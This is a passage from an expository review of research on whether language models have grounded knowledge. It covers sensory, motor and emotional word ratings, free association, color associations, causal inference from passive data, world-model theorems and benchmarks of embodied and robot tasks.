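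Xu and colleagues looked for evidence that training on images explained why GPT-4 and Gemini did better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM. They reasoned that images should help most on dimensions closely related to sight. In the human ratings, how easy something is to imagine correlates strongly with how visible it is (0.69), while taste barely correlates with visibility (0.01). The strength of a dimension's correlation with visibility accounted for 70% of the variation between dimensions in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

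The pattern is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than access to images, and it is unclear whether GPT-4 had that access. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, and it dates from the same month in which Xu and colleagues finished collecting GPT-4's ratings. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

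These models are all old now. The most useful repeat on newer ones is *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026). It had 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including color, touch, emotion, morality and self-motion, and correlated their ratings with human ones. The next table gives some of the results. Its last column comes from a different task, in which the models listed what they associated with an abstract word.

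| Model | Sensory ratings | Motor ratings | Listing properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The sensory gap that Xu and colleagues found has mostly closed. Much of the improvement seems to come from model size, since Llama 3.1, which never trained on images, scored −0.16 with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. Qwen3-VL 8B, which did train on images, scored far below its text-only relative Qwen3 8B. Training on images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good sensory ratings.

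The motor gap has not closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12, but the much smaller Gemma 3 12B reached 0.69, so the records apparently do contain most of the information needed for this test. "Motor" here also means a single dimension, self-motion, and a large model may understand that phrase differently from the human raters. A river, for example, moves by itself but isn't an action anyone performs. This test is therefore weaker evidence about bodily movement than the Lancaster Norms, which cover five body parts.

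The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.76 on average across all 14 dimensions. Chlapanis and colleagues compare this with a human ceiling, an estimate of how closely the average ratings of two separate groups of people would agree. They put the ceiling at about 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix, where they show the calculation. The best model is either noticeably below the human ceiling or almost at it, depending on which figure is used.

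The models could have memorized the published ratings, since all of these collections are public. But the Lancaster Norms contain both sensory and motor ratings for the same words, and a model that had memorized them should have done well on both.

### What comes to mind for "justice"

A rating question specifies what the model should consider. In the main part of *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two experiments in which people had to come up with the content themselves. In the first, the model had to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun".

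Another model then sorted each answer into one of four categories. A hug counted as something people sense or do, friends as social, joy as an internal state, and the sun as only a verbal association. The results barely changed when people re-sorted three models' answers by hand. For each noun, the researchers compared the share of answers in each category with the share in the human data.

The best correlation was 0.375, from Llama 3.1 70B, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. The models listed too many verbal associations and too few emotions and other internal states. They listed about as many sensory properties as people did, but often for different words. Larger models did no better. In the Gemma family, the model with 27 billion weights scored 0.20 and the one with 4 billion scored 0.27.

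In the second experiment, the models wrote five clues to help a partner guess a word. On the 236 abstract words, the best score was 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.91. The first experiment had compared answers in English with human data on German words, so translation might have explained part of the gap it found. The similar result in the second experiment makes translation less likely to be the main reason.

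In both experiments, the three leading models that the researchers compared most closely, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Their difference from people is therefore not specific to one company's training.

The contrast between 0.36 and 0.91 makes the gap look wider than it is. The ceiling of 0.91 is a correlation between two groups' averages, and averaging removes the differences between individuals. About 30 people gave clues for each word. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, a ceiling of 0.91 for groups of that size implies that one person's clues would correlate at about 0.48 with a group's average. One model is arguably more like one person than like a group. However, the model had ten attempts, which smooth out random variation, and a person with ten attempts would probably do better than 0.48. A gap remains,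 but it is much smaller when the model is compared with a single person.

The models did better with concrete words, and Chlapanis and colleagues also conclude from this that the problem is specific to abstract concepts. But the best score on concrete words was 0.53 against a ceiling of at least 0.92, so the problem looks more like a general difference in what models mention that is larger for abstract words.

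### Features inside the model

If models can rate words well but list unusual things, the relevant information might be inside them but not affect the lists. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this information in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then check what each feature responds to.

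The researchers took 426 nouns that were strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract, and had another model write ten sentences for each noun that ended with it and made it easy to guess. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active just as the model under study was about to produce it. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns of the same kind. They then asked the models to list properties of each of the 751 nouns from the rating experiment, and checked whether the candidates' activity followed the human ratings.

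For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. Some features matched the human ratings more closely than the model's stated ratings did. Correlations were weaker for features for space, time and quantity.

A correlation does not show that a feature affects the model's output, so the researchers also tried steering. They fixed one feature at a high value in Gemma 3 4B and had the model list properties again. Turning up the social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points. The feature for internal states raised the share of internal-state properties by 9.4 points, and the sensory and motor features each raised the share of sensorimotor properties by about 5 points.

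This shows that the features influence the lists, but turning one up does not make a model's associations humanlike. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the steering only as a check on the features. Steering shifts the associations for every word in the same direction, whereas people mention feelings for some words and not for others. The features also don't match their labels exactly. One sensory feature responds mainly to food, and one social feature responds mainly to family relations. A feature for food words could help predict text without having much to do with taste.

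### The color of a made-up word

Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* describes a study of color metaphors that tested free association in another way, by asking about words that have no established color. Douglas Guilbeault and his colleagues recruited more than 500 men with normal color vision and more than 150 colorblind men, and asked them which of a dozen colors best and least matched words such as "math", "shame" or the invented "gricker". They put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times.

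For any given word, 20% to 40% of the men in each group chose the same color, compared with about 8% expected by chance. They most often chose blue for "math" and gray for "gricker". GPT-3.5 also had consistent preferences, choosing blue for "math" even more strongly than people did, but it overwhelmingly chose green for "gricker". Colorblind men and men with normal vision agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the model.

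The model did worst on opposites. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", while the model chose purple. It also had more trouble with new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy", according to USC Chan, one researcher's department. When asked for their reasons, people cited bodily experience more often than the model did, and professional painters cited it most often.

Guilbeault takes this as evidence that direct experience of color matters, but the results could also reflect what people learn from language and culture. The opposite of blue on a color wheel is orange or yellow, depending on the wheel. Pink is its opposite mainly in baby clothes, which suggests that people learn the pairing from their culture. Colorblind men may agree with the others because limited experience of color is enough, or because much of what the task measures comes from language and culture.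 *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* also finds that colorblind people closely match everyone else in how they link colors to feelings. Painters may talk about pigment because it is part of their job.

A later model did not show these failures on a related task. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how strongly 71 colors go with 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice". Its ratings correlated strongly with those of 720 people. The people had seen patches of color, while GPT-4 in the first experiment received only hex codes, the strings of letters and digits that specify colors on web pages.

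Those codes also suggest how a model could learn about color from text. The code #FF7F00 means full red, half green and no blue, which makes orange. Web pages contain huge numbers of these codes, next to words about what the page shows. A model that learns to predict the codes learns to connect concepts with precise mixtures of light, including shades that have no common name. Other studies that Mukherjee and colleagues cite recovered the coordinates of colors from the internal activity of language models. Text can therefore preserve a good deal of perceptual structure that nobody set out to describe.

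### Knowledge that stays unused

The evidence fits two readings. Models may lack the knowledge that people get from sensing, moving and feeling, or they may have much of it but use it only when something prompts them to.

For emotion, the second reading is clearly better. In *The Grounding Gap*, even the smallest models gave reasonable ratings of which words relate to feelings, and nearly all of them scored above 0.68. Yet feelings were the most conspicuous omission from the models' lists. For the senses, the large models of 2026 show the same combination of good ratings and odd lists. Knowledge of movement is the most likely to be missing, though the result from Gemma 3 12B is some evidence against this. Rating words from 1 to 7 also requires very little knowledge, since a model can know that people experience a jar with their hands without knowing how hard to twist the lid.

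A lack of experience may change which facts a person uses, even when the person knows those facts. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them. Kim and colleagues also note that even blind people who know that bananas are yellow pay less attention to color when judging which objects are alike. Presumably this is because color has never helped them find things. Lack of experience could affect models in the same way.

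Training might also explain the lists, without reference to experience. Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and someone trying to be informative about "justice" will probably say "law" and "fairness" before "anger". Comparing models before and after that stage of training would help separate the two explanations. If the lists become less like people's afterwards, that training is at least part of the cause.

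Whether a model's odd associations matter depends on who chooses the question. They make little difference when a person asks directly and the model answers correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4's ratings to choose colors for charts, then asking people what the colors stood for. People could interpret the colors, in some cases better than those chosen from human ratings. A designer who wants a readable chart doesn't need to know whether the model arrived at its ratings the way a person would.

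In response to an open-ended request, a model may leave out feelings it could describe if asked. Suppose a manager asks for a plan to announce layoffs. If asked how the staff will feel, the model will probably give a good answer about fear and shame. But if those feelings are not among the first things the model associates with "layoff", its plan might cover severance pay and the timing of the email and omit the staff's feelings. Lists of four words about single nouns can't show how often this happens in real advice. If it does happen, asking a second model may not help much, because the models' lists resemble one another more than they resemble people's.

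## Learning by watching and learning by acting

Xu and colleagues suggested that concepts of action may depend on acting. The best-known evidence for this kind of idea is a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and brought them out in pairs, for three hours a day, into a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around through a linkage, so the second kitten saw much the same things but could not walk.

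Held and Hein then tested both on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to learn to see properly. This would be a problem for anything that learns from records, because the passengers had nearly perfect records and lacked only control over them.

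*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which Held's team let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was a passenger. The kittens passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second, so the passengers had not simply become too timid to react. But other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and one team suspected that the passengers had been bored. The team gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch from a cart that never moved, and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups passed the cliff test, although only the drivers had made their cart move.

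The cliff test also measures where a kitten steps, which is only indirect evidence of what it sees. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (2020) reports the suggestion that the passenger kittens saw the drop but had not yet learned to use what they saw to guide their steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that watching teaches nothing about the world.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

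The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers which things tend to occur together. The second, doing, covers what will happen if someone intervenes, which means setting something to a value instead of just observing the value it has. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Pearl's argument that a system that only fits observed data stays on the first level, whatever it is trained to optimize.

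Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 houses after a flood. The records show which owners laid sandbags and which houses stayed dry. They do not show that half the houses stand on low ground, where most owners laid sandbags because they expected flooding.

| Houses | Dry with sandbags | Dry without sandbags |
|---|---|---|
| Low ground | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| High ground | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
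| All | 295 of 500 (59%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

Sandbags help on low ground and on high ground. But the insurer sees only the last row, where houses with sandbags did much worse. Low ground is a hidden common cause, since it leads both to sandbags and to flooding. The two questions one might ask about sandbags weight the same numbers differently:

P(dry | sandbags) = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59

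P(dry | do(sandbags)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725

The weights in the first line are the shares of low and high houses among those with sandbags. In the second line, "do" means that someone lays sandbags at every house, low or high, so the weights are the shares among all houses. If nobody laid sandbags, 65% of houses would stay dry. Sandbags therefore save 75 houses in 1,000, although they look harmful in the insurer's records.

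More records of the same kind would not help. In another town, the height of the ground might make no difference and sandbags might really trap water, so that 59% of houses with sandbags stay dry, compared with 80% of houses without them. That town's insurer would have the same file, so no method of analysis can tell from the file alone whether sandbags help or do harm.

Observation is still useful. If the insurer recorded the height of each house and knew that nothing else mattered, the second formula would give the right answer without any experiment. In some special cases, it is even possible to tell from the data which variable causes which. But in general, predicting the effect of an action requires facts that observation does not supply, so someone has to assume them or find them out by acting.

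Even experiments do not settle every question on the third level. One such question is whether sandbags would have saved a house on low ground that flooded without them. If a perfect experiment showed that 40% of such houses stay dry without sandbags and 50% with them, sandbags could have saved anywhere from one in six to five in six of the flooded houses. The share is above one in six only if sandbags also flood some houses that would have stayed dry, so an exact answer of one in six requires assuming that they never do.

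### An imitator that mistakes its guesses for evidence

A system that learns by imitation has a version of the insurer's problem with its own behavior. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which show the choice and the result but not what the expert knew.

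The model makes the right predictions. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model is certain that the box contains a prize, and it always does.

Now the model has to play. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. It then applies the same rule as before and concludes that the prize must be in box 1 because box 1 has been opened. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The true chance of a prize is still 1/2, so the model should have stayed uncertain. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

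The mistake is to reason backward from the choice to the location of the prize. This works for the expert, whose choice depended on the location, but the model's choice depended on a coin flip. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two ways of updating are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

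The second formula drops the middle factor, which measures how likely the expert would have been to take that action. The model can then learn from what its action leads to, but not from having taken it.

Ortega and colleagues also tried both rules on a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25% each. The expert mostly knows which machine is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and loses. Under the first rule, the choice counts six to one in favor of machine 3 being the best and the loss counts three to one against, so the probability that it is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 even though it lost. Under the second rule, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to 1/13.

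In one run with the first rule, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, even though machine 1 was the best. In another run it settled mostly on machine 2, and in the third it happened to find machine 1. With the second rule, it ended up playing mostly machine 1 in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why this happens.

A language model acts by writing words. A doctor who writes that a wrist is broken has usually seen the X-ray. A model trained on such notes might write "broken" because the word is likely, then continue as if an X-ray had shown a fracture. Ortega and colleagues add that if such output goes back into the training data, further training will only reinforce the error.

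The problem disappears when the model's input includes everything the expert's choice depended on. If the prompt includes the X-ray report, the word "broken" adds no evidence about the wrist, and both formulas give the same answer. The problem is also small when the rest of the input makes the hidden fact nearly certain. This is probably why chatbots do so well on questions that contain everything an expert would need.

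Training can also remove the problem, but recordings of experts are generally not enough. In the method that Ortega and colleagues propose, the learner makes a choice, and the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The less probability the learner gave the expert's choice, the larger its penalty. This requires an expert who is available to respond. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 2, but the learner picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Filling that in from a recording in which the expert opened box 1 makes things worse, because box 1 held the prize in all of those recordings. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it treats actions as choices and lets the learner see their results.

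### Reading about other people's experiments

Pearl's argument applies to a learner that has only observations, but much human writing describes interventions. If a town council drew lots to decide which houses got sandbags, its published report would give 72.5% and 65%, and a reader could learn from those figures that sandbags work. Lampinen and colleagues write, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." It matters whether someone set the variable, but that person need not be the learner.

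Reading old results does not help with a new system, so Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a passive learner could learn to experiment. Their expert starts with no more knowledge than the learner. It experiments by changing each variable in turn, then uses the results to pursue a goal. The experiments are easy to copy. After copying them, the learner has seen everything the expert's later choices depend on, and that is the condition for safe imitation.

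In the first experiment, the expert worked with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. The learner trained only by imitating recordings of the expert, and D never influenced E in those recordings, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the learner had to make E as large as possible. It performed close to the best possible level, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules based on correlation. Further tests showed that the learner succeeded only when it could intervene in the new system during the test, rather than just watch it.

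Another experiment used a game in which either the color, shape or texture of an object determined the reward, and a player could change an object to find out which. Agents learned to do this much more readily when they also had to predict explanations, such as a sentence stating that shape was the feature that mattered. Explanations helped even when every rewarding object in the data stood out in all three features, so that the data could not show which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape then chose objects by shape. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could supply the "reference to the world outside the data" that Pearl found missing.

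The researchers gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had been trained only to predict text. After four worked examples in which two of the features mattered, Chinchilla could handle a case in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well, and all their systems were small, with few possible experiments. They also expect that training with action will generally give better results. Still, the study shows that a model trained by watching can experiment.

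In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) makes the bolder claim that training on text is itself much like experimenting. Someone in an unfamiliar room finds out which switch works which light by flipping them one at a time. Text offers similar comparisons. The sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" still ends in "Hund" if "token" replaces "word", but not if "French" replaces "German" or "cat" replaces "dog". A network that misjudges which of these changes matter will predict some sentences badly, and training will correct it.

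Pietsch applies the same reasoning to misleading correlations. Rain wets the street, and people in raincoats indicate a wet street 95% of the time. A model that relies only on rain will always be right, and giving any weight to raincoats will lead it to make mistakes, so training should teach it to ignore them.

But this only works if the text mentions the rain. If it mentions only raincoats and wet streets, raincoats are the best available predictor of wet streets, and the model cannot tell that handing them out won't wet the pavement. Pietsch acknowledges that the text must vary enough, and that everything relevant must either be in it or stay constant. He also shows that training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data. For the insurer's file, those frequencies are 59% and 80%. A perfectly trained predictor would reproduce this comparison, which is correct as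 a prediction but misleading.

The analogy with experiments also leaves out the experimenter's ability to choose what to test. A person at a wall of switches can flip the one nobody has tried, but a model in training gets only the variation that writers happened to produce. If two things always appear together in text, the model cannot separate them. Text is most useful for learning about causes when people have already separated those causes and written down how.

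### Experiments and correlations side by side

A model that has learned from both experiments and correlations still needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested this with artificial worlds built like the flood example. In each world, a hidden common cause pushed two quantities, X and Y, in opposite directions, so they were negatively correlated even though raising X raised Y.

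Xun trained three small models from scratch, one for records from experiments on X, one for records from observation, and one for both. Each model received a few records from a world it had never seen and had to predict what Y would be if someone set X to each of several values. The table shows how the models did on the same 50 worlds.

| Records supplied | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
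|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Experiments and observations | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |

The last row is the least surprising, since observations alone do not reveal the effect. The middle row is more worrying because that model was given experimental results, and doubling their number did not help. When Xun deleted the observations and changed nothing else, the model's average prediction went from slightly the wrong direction to the right direction and 56% of the true size. The model had learned to use experimental results but stopped using them when correlations were present.

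The score of 41 out of 50 is less impressive than it looks. Raising X raised Y in every training and test world, so a program that always predicted an increase would have scored 50. Xun found that the models had partly learned to do this. On textbook problems where the effect could be positive or negative, the experiments-only model got the direction wrong in 24 of the 27 cases where it was negative.

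Xun then retrained the models on worlds with effects in both directions. In such worlds, the experiments-only model recovered 74% of the true effect, while the mixed-evidence model recovered almost none of it. This result is better evidence for Xun's conclusion than the original score. However, the retrained models still tended to predict an increase on the textbook problems.

These models had 25.7 million weights, about 1/300 as many as an 8-billion-weight model, and they read rows of numbers instead of sentences. Versions with 0.93 billion weights were worse at using experiments. The experiments-only model got 14 of 50 worlds right, and the one with mixed evidence got 12 of the 44 in which it gave a readable answer. The experiments-only model still gave wrong directions less often, in 3 of 50 worlds against 14 of 44. Xun could not tell whether the decline came from the size or from the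 training.

So it is unclear whether large chatbots behave the same way. If they do, someone who pastes both the insurer's file and the council's trial into one prompt might get an answer based on the file, even if the model could interpret the trial correctly when given the trial alone.

### What a capable agent must contain

A system's abilities can also show what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

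The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who sees only what the agent does when given various goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

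|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a sticking door opens on 80% of pushes, and an agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, its choices reveal how often the door opens to within 6 percentage points. With 10,001 subgoals, the error is at most 0.6 points.

The proof uses bets in which the agent chooses between two goals. One is to step left and then have the door open at most 70 times in 100 pushes. The other is to step right and then have it open more than 70 times. A competent agent steps right, because a door that opens 80% of the time will probably open more than 70 times. If the number in the bet rises to 90, it should step left. The number at which it switches reveals the probability. An agent that always bets well must have this information somewhere in the rules that determine its behavior.

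The theorem does not cover agents whose goals extend only to their next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly without containing any information about the probabilities. They also tested an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the model they extracted from it still became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

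That agent had learned from a log of random actions. Random choices cannot depend on anything hidden, so the log amounted to a long series of experiments. That is why, in this small example, the agent got a good model of its environment from records.

The theorem shows that the information is there, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, which the agent can predict without knowing how things in the environment affect one another. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to the environment itself must have learned an approximate causal model. An insurer needs only the 59% and 80% figures to set premiums for the existing town, but it needs to know about the low ground if it must also set them after the council starts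 giving everyone sandbags. Richens and Everitt's proof covers decisions that do not affect the environment, such as an insurer's estimate of the risk, which does not affect the river.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions for agents with δ below 1/2. For goals with up to 2n + 1 subgoals, the error is at most

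√(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

For the same door and 201 subgoals, this gives 6.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 from the original bound.

The new theorem holds even for an agent that can see nothing, because the agent's goals refer to the real state of the world. A blind agent can win its bets about the door without ever finding out that it won, but only if the right probability is already built into its behavior. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. A chatbot that only has to produce answers that look right to raters has this kind of goal, so the theorem does not show that it contains a model of anything beyond what raters will accept.

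These theorems do not require the agent to have a body. An action is anything that changes which state comes next, so typing a command is an action just as pushing a door is. A program that can reliably carry out long tasks on a computer must therefore contain a model of how the computer responds, at least to the extent that the computer fits the theorems' assumptions. This holds whether the program learned from manuals, logs, its own attempts or an interactive simulator.

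The model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, and Held's work suggests that what people learn from practice can be just as specific. Bermejo and colleagues describe a study of volunteers who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those who steered themselves in a wheelchair did not, although they too chose where to go and saw the results.

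## What cameras, simulators and robot bodies add

The volunteers in wheelchairs could see and steer, but they didn't learn what the others learned by walking. AI systems also have partial access to the world. The table orders the main kinds of access by what the system receives and what it can change.

| Kind of access | What the system receives | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | A scene at one moment | Nothing |
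| Video | How scenes change over time | Nothing |
| Learned simulator | Another model's prediction of what its actions would do | The simulated scene |
| Software environment | The actual results of its actions | Files, programs, game worlds |
| Robot | Camera images, sometimes joint positions and forces | Physical objects and its own position |

The last row is the closest to what people have, but the most expensive. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that there is often no easy way to reset a real-world situation and try again. Much recent work therefore focuses on getting as much as possible from the rows above.

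### How the newer systems work

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of video clips. The model predicts a representation of each hidden part rather than its pixels. This representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter.

This stage used more than a million hours of internet video and no action data. The developers then froze the video network and trained a second one, with 300 million weights, to predict the representation of the next frame from the earlier frames and the robot's action. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, this second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video. To plan, the system compares the predicted results of possible actions with its goal, starts on the best option, then looks again. It could control real robot arms without training on the particular tasks. Its training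 included more than 16,000 hours of other video for every hour of robot video, so most of what it learned about how things look and move came from video rather than from acting.

Project Genie, which Google released in January 2026, instead generates pictures of a scene from an image or a short text, producing new frames as the user moves. A robot's control system could practice in such a scene, but it would learn the generator's mistakes along with its physics. Mint reports that the scenes start to degrade after about 60 seconds, and that the next aisle of a generated shop does not exist until the user walks into it. Video also leaves things out, such as the smell of rotting fish in a shop and the broken freezer at the back that is causing the rot.

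A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes the usual training method. Developers take a multimodal model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot remotely. The model learns to output movements instead of words. If someone tells the robot to put an apple in a bowl, the model's knowledge of what apples look like and what "in" means comes mainly from the web, while its knowledge of how far to reach and when to close the gripper comes from the demonstrations. This division is approximate, because the second stage of training usually changes the weights that store what the model learned in the first.

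### Scores beside human scores

In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture, described how one object would move, and asked about the result, such as whether the object would then be hidden. On photos of real tabletops, GPT-6 Astra was right 89.9% of the time and people 77.2%. In simulated homes, the model scored 60.2% and people 64.2%, but that difference could easily be chance because there were only 120 human answers.

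The next table lists these results with some older ones. The first three rows come from *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025), and the fourth comes from *Show, Don't Tell* (2026).

| Test | Best general model | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in 3D scenes (EmbodiedEval) | GPT-4o | 25% | 97% |
| Questions about first-person scenes (ECBench) | GPT-4o | 50% | 95% |
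| Point-light figures, one person | GPT-4o | 40% | 93% |
| Mixed spatial tasks (SpatialGen-Bench) | GPT-5.4 | 61% | 88% |
| Imagined movements, simulated homes (FlowBench) | GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 64% |
| Imagined movements, real photos (FlowBench) | GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 77% |

The tests differ too much for the rows to form a trend, but the last row shows that a model without a body can beat people at a task that seems to call for spatial imagination. The model may not solve the task the way people do. The questions about real photos gave each movement in centimeters, along with the width of a visible object, so a model could answer many of them by measuring and adding. GPT-6 Astra also did 3 points better, and Claude Fable 5.1 did 5 points better, when they saw a photo of the outcome instead of having to imagine it. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports a similar mismatch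 between accuracy and strategy in predicting physical events in video.

Models are still weak at working out how a scene looks from another viewpoint. In *Show, Don't Tell*, the best model scored 51 points below people on this. *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 84% on a test of piecing a scene together from several pictures, but 57% on a test of where things are from a given camera's or person's point of view. Some apparent gaps between models and people come from how researchers run the models. In *StateSight* (Lin, 2026), 30 people scored 69% at counting partly hidden blocks and GPT-5.5 scored 33%, but Lin had switched off the model's reasoning.

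Leading models are already good at acting in software. On *SpaceAct* (2026), a set of tasks in 3D software environments, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%. On *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests navigation in a game world, GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%, up from 50.6% for Opus 5.

The same two models did much worse at controlling robot arms and grippers. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, measured success rates of 47.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of ten models, and 41.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A model might move the gripper precisely but fail to grasp the object, or aim for the outside of a fixture when the object belonged in its basin. How well a model answered questions about a scene did not reliably predict how well it could act in one. Qwen-Max nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on spatial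 questions, with 68.9% against 69.4%, but completed only 36.9% of planning tasks, compared with 80.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Dots on a moving body

The point-light test concerns bodies most directly. Kadambi and colleagues made 228 clips from recordings of real movements, 158 showing one person and 70 showing two. The models had to pick the right action or intention from three options and describe what they saw. Two human participants got about 93% right. The models averaged between 34% and 41% on clips of one person, where guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 33%.

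Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on single figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized still displays much better than Gemini 2.0 had, but scored only 29% when choosing the action of a single moving figure. It did better with pairs of figures, perhaps because facing each other narrows down what two people could be doing.

The models also received only eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels square. At a typical 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, which is too short to show a jumping jack. If the two human raters watched whole clips, they had much more information than the models. Kadambi and colleagues list the small number of frames as a possible cause, alongside the lack of a body.

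They also suggest training models on sparse displays like these. If a model without a body then recognized actions that were not in its training clips, the low scores would have come from missing data. The published scores are from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### The same model before and after

Test scores cannot show whether a new kind of training changes a model's concepts or only its skill at the task. Comparing the same model before and after the training is more informative.

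Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* for seven language models and the versions of them further trained on images. They described scenes in words and asked questions that required knowing which categories contain which. For instance, a question about a dog might become a question about a mammal. A model got credit only if it also gave the right answers about four wrong categories.

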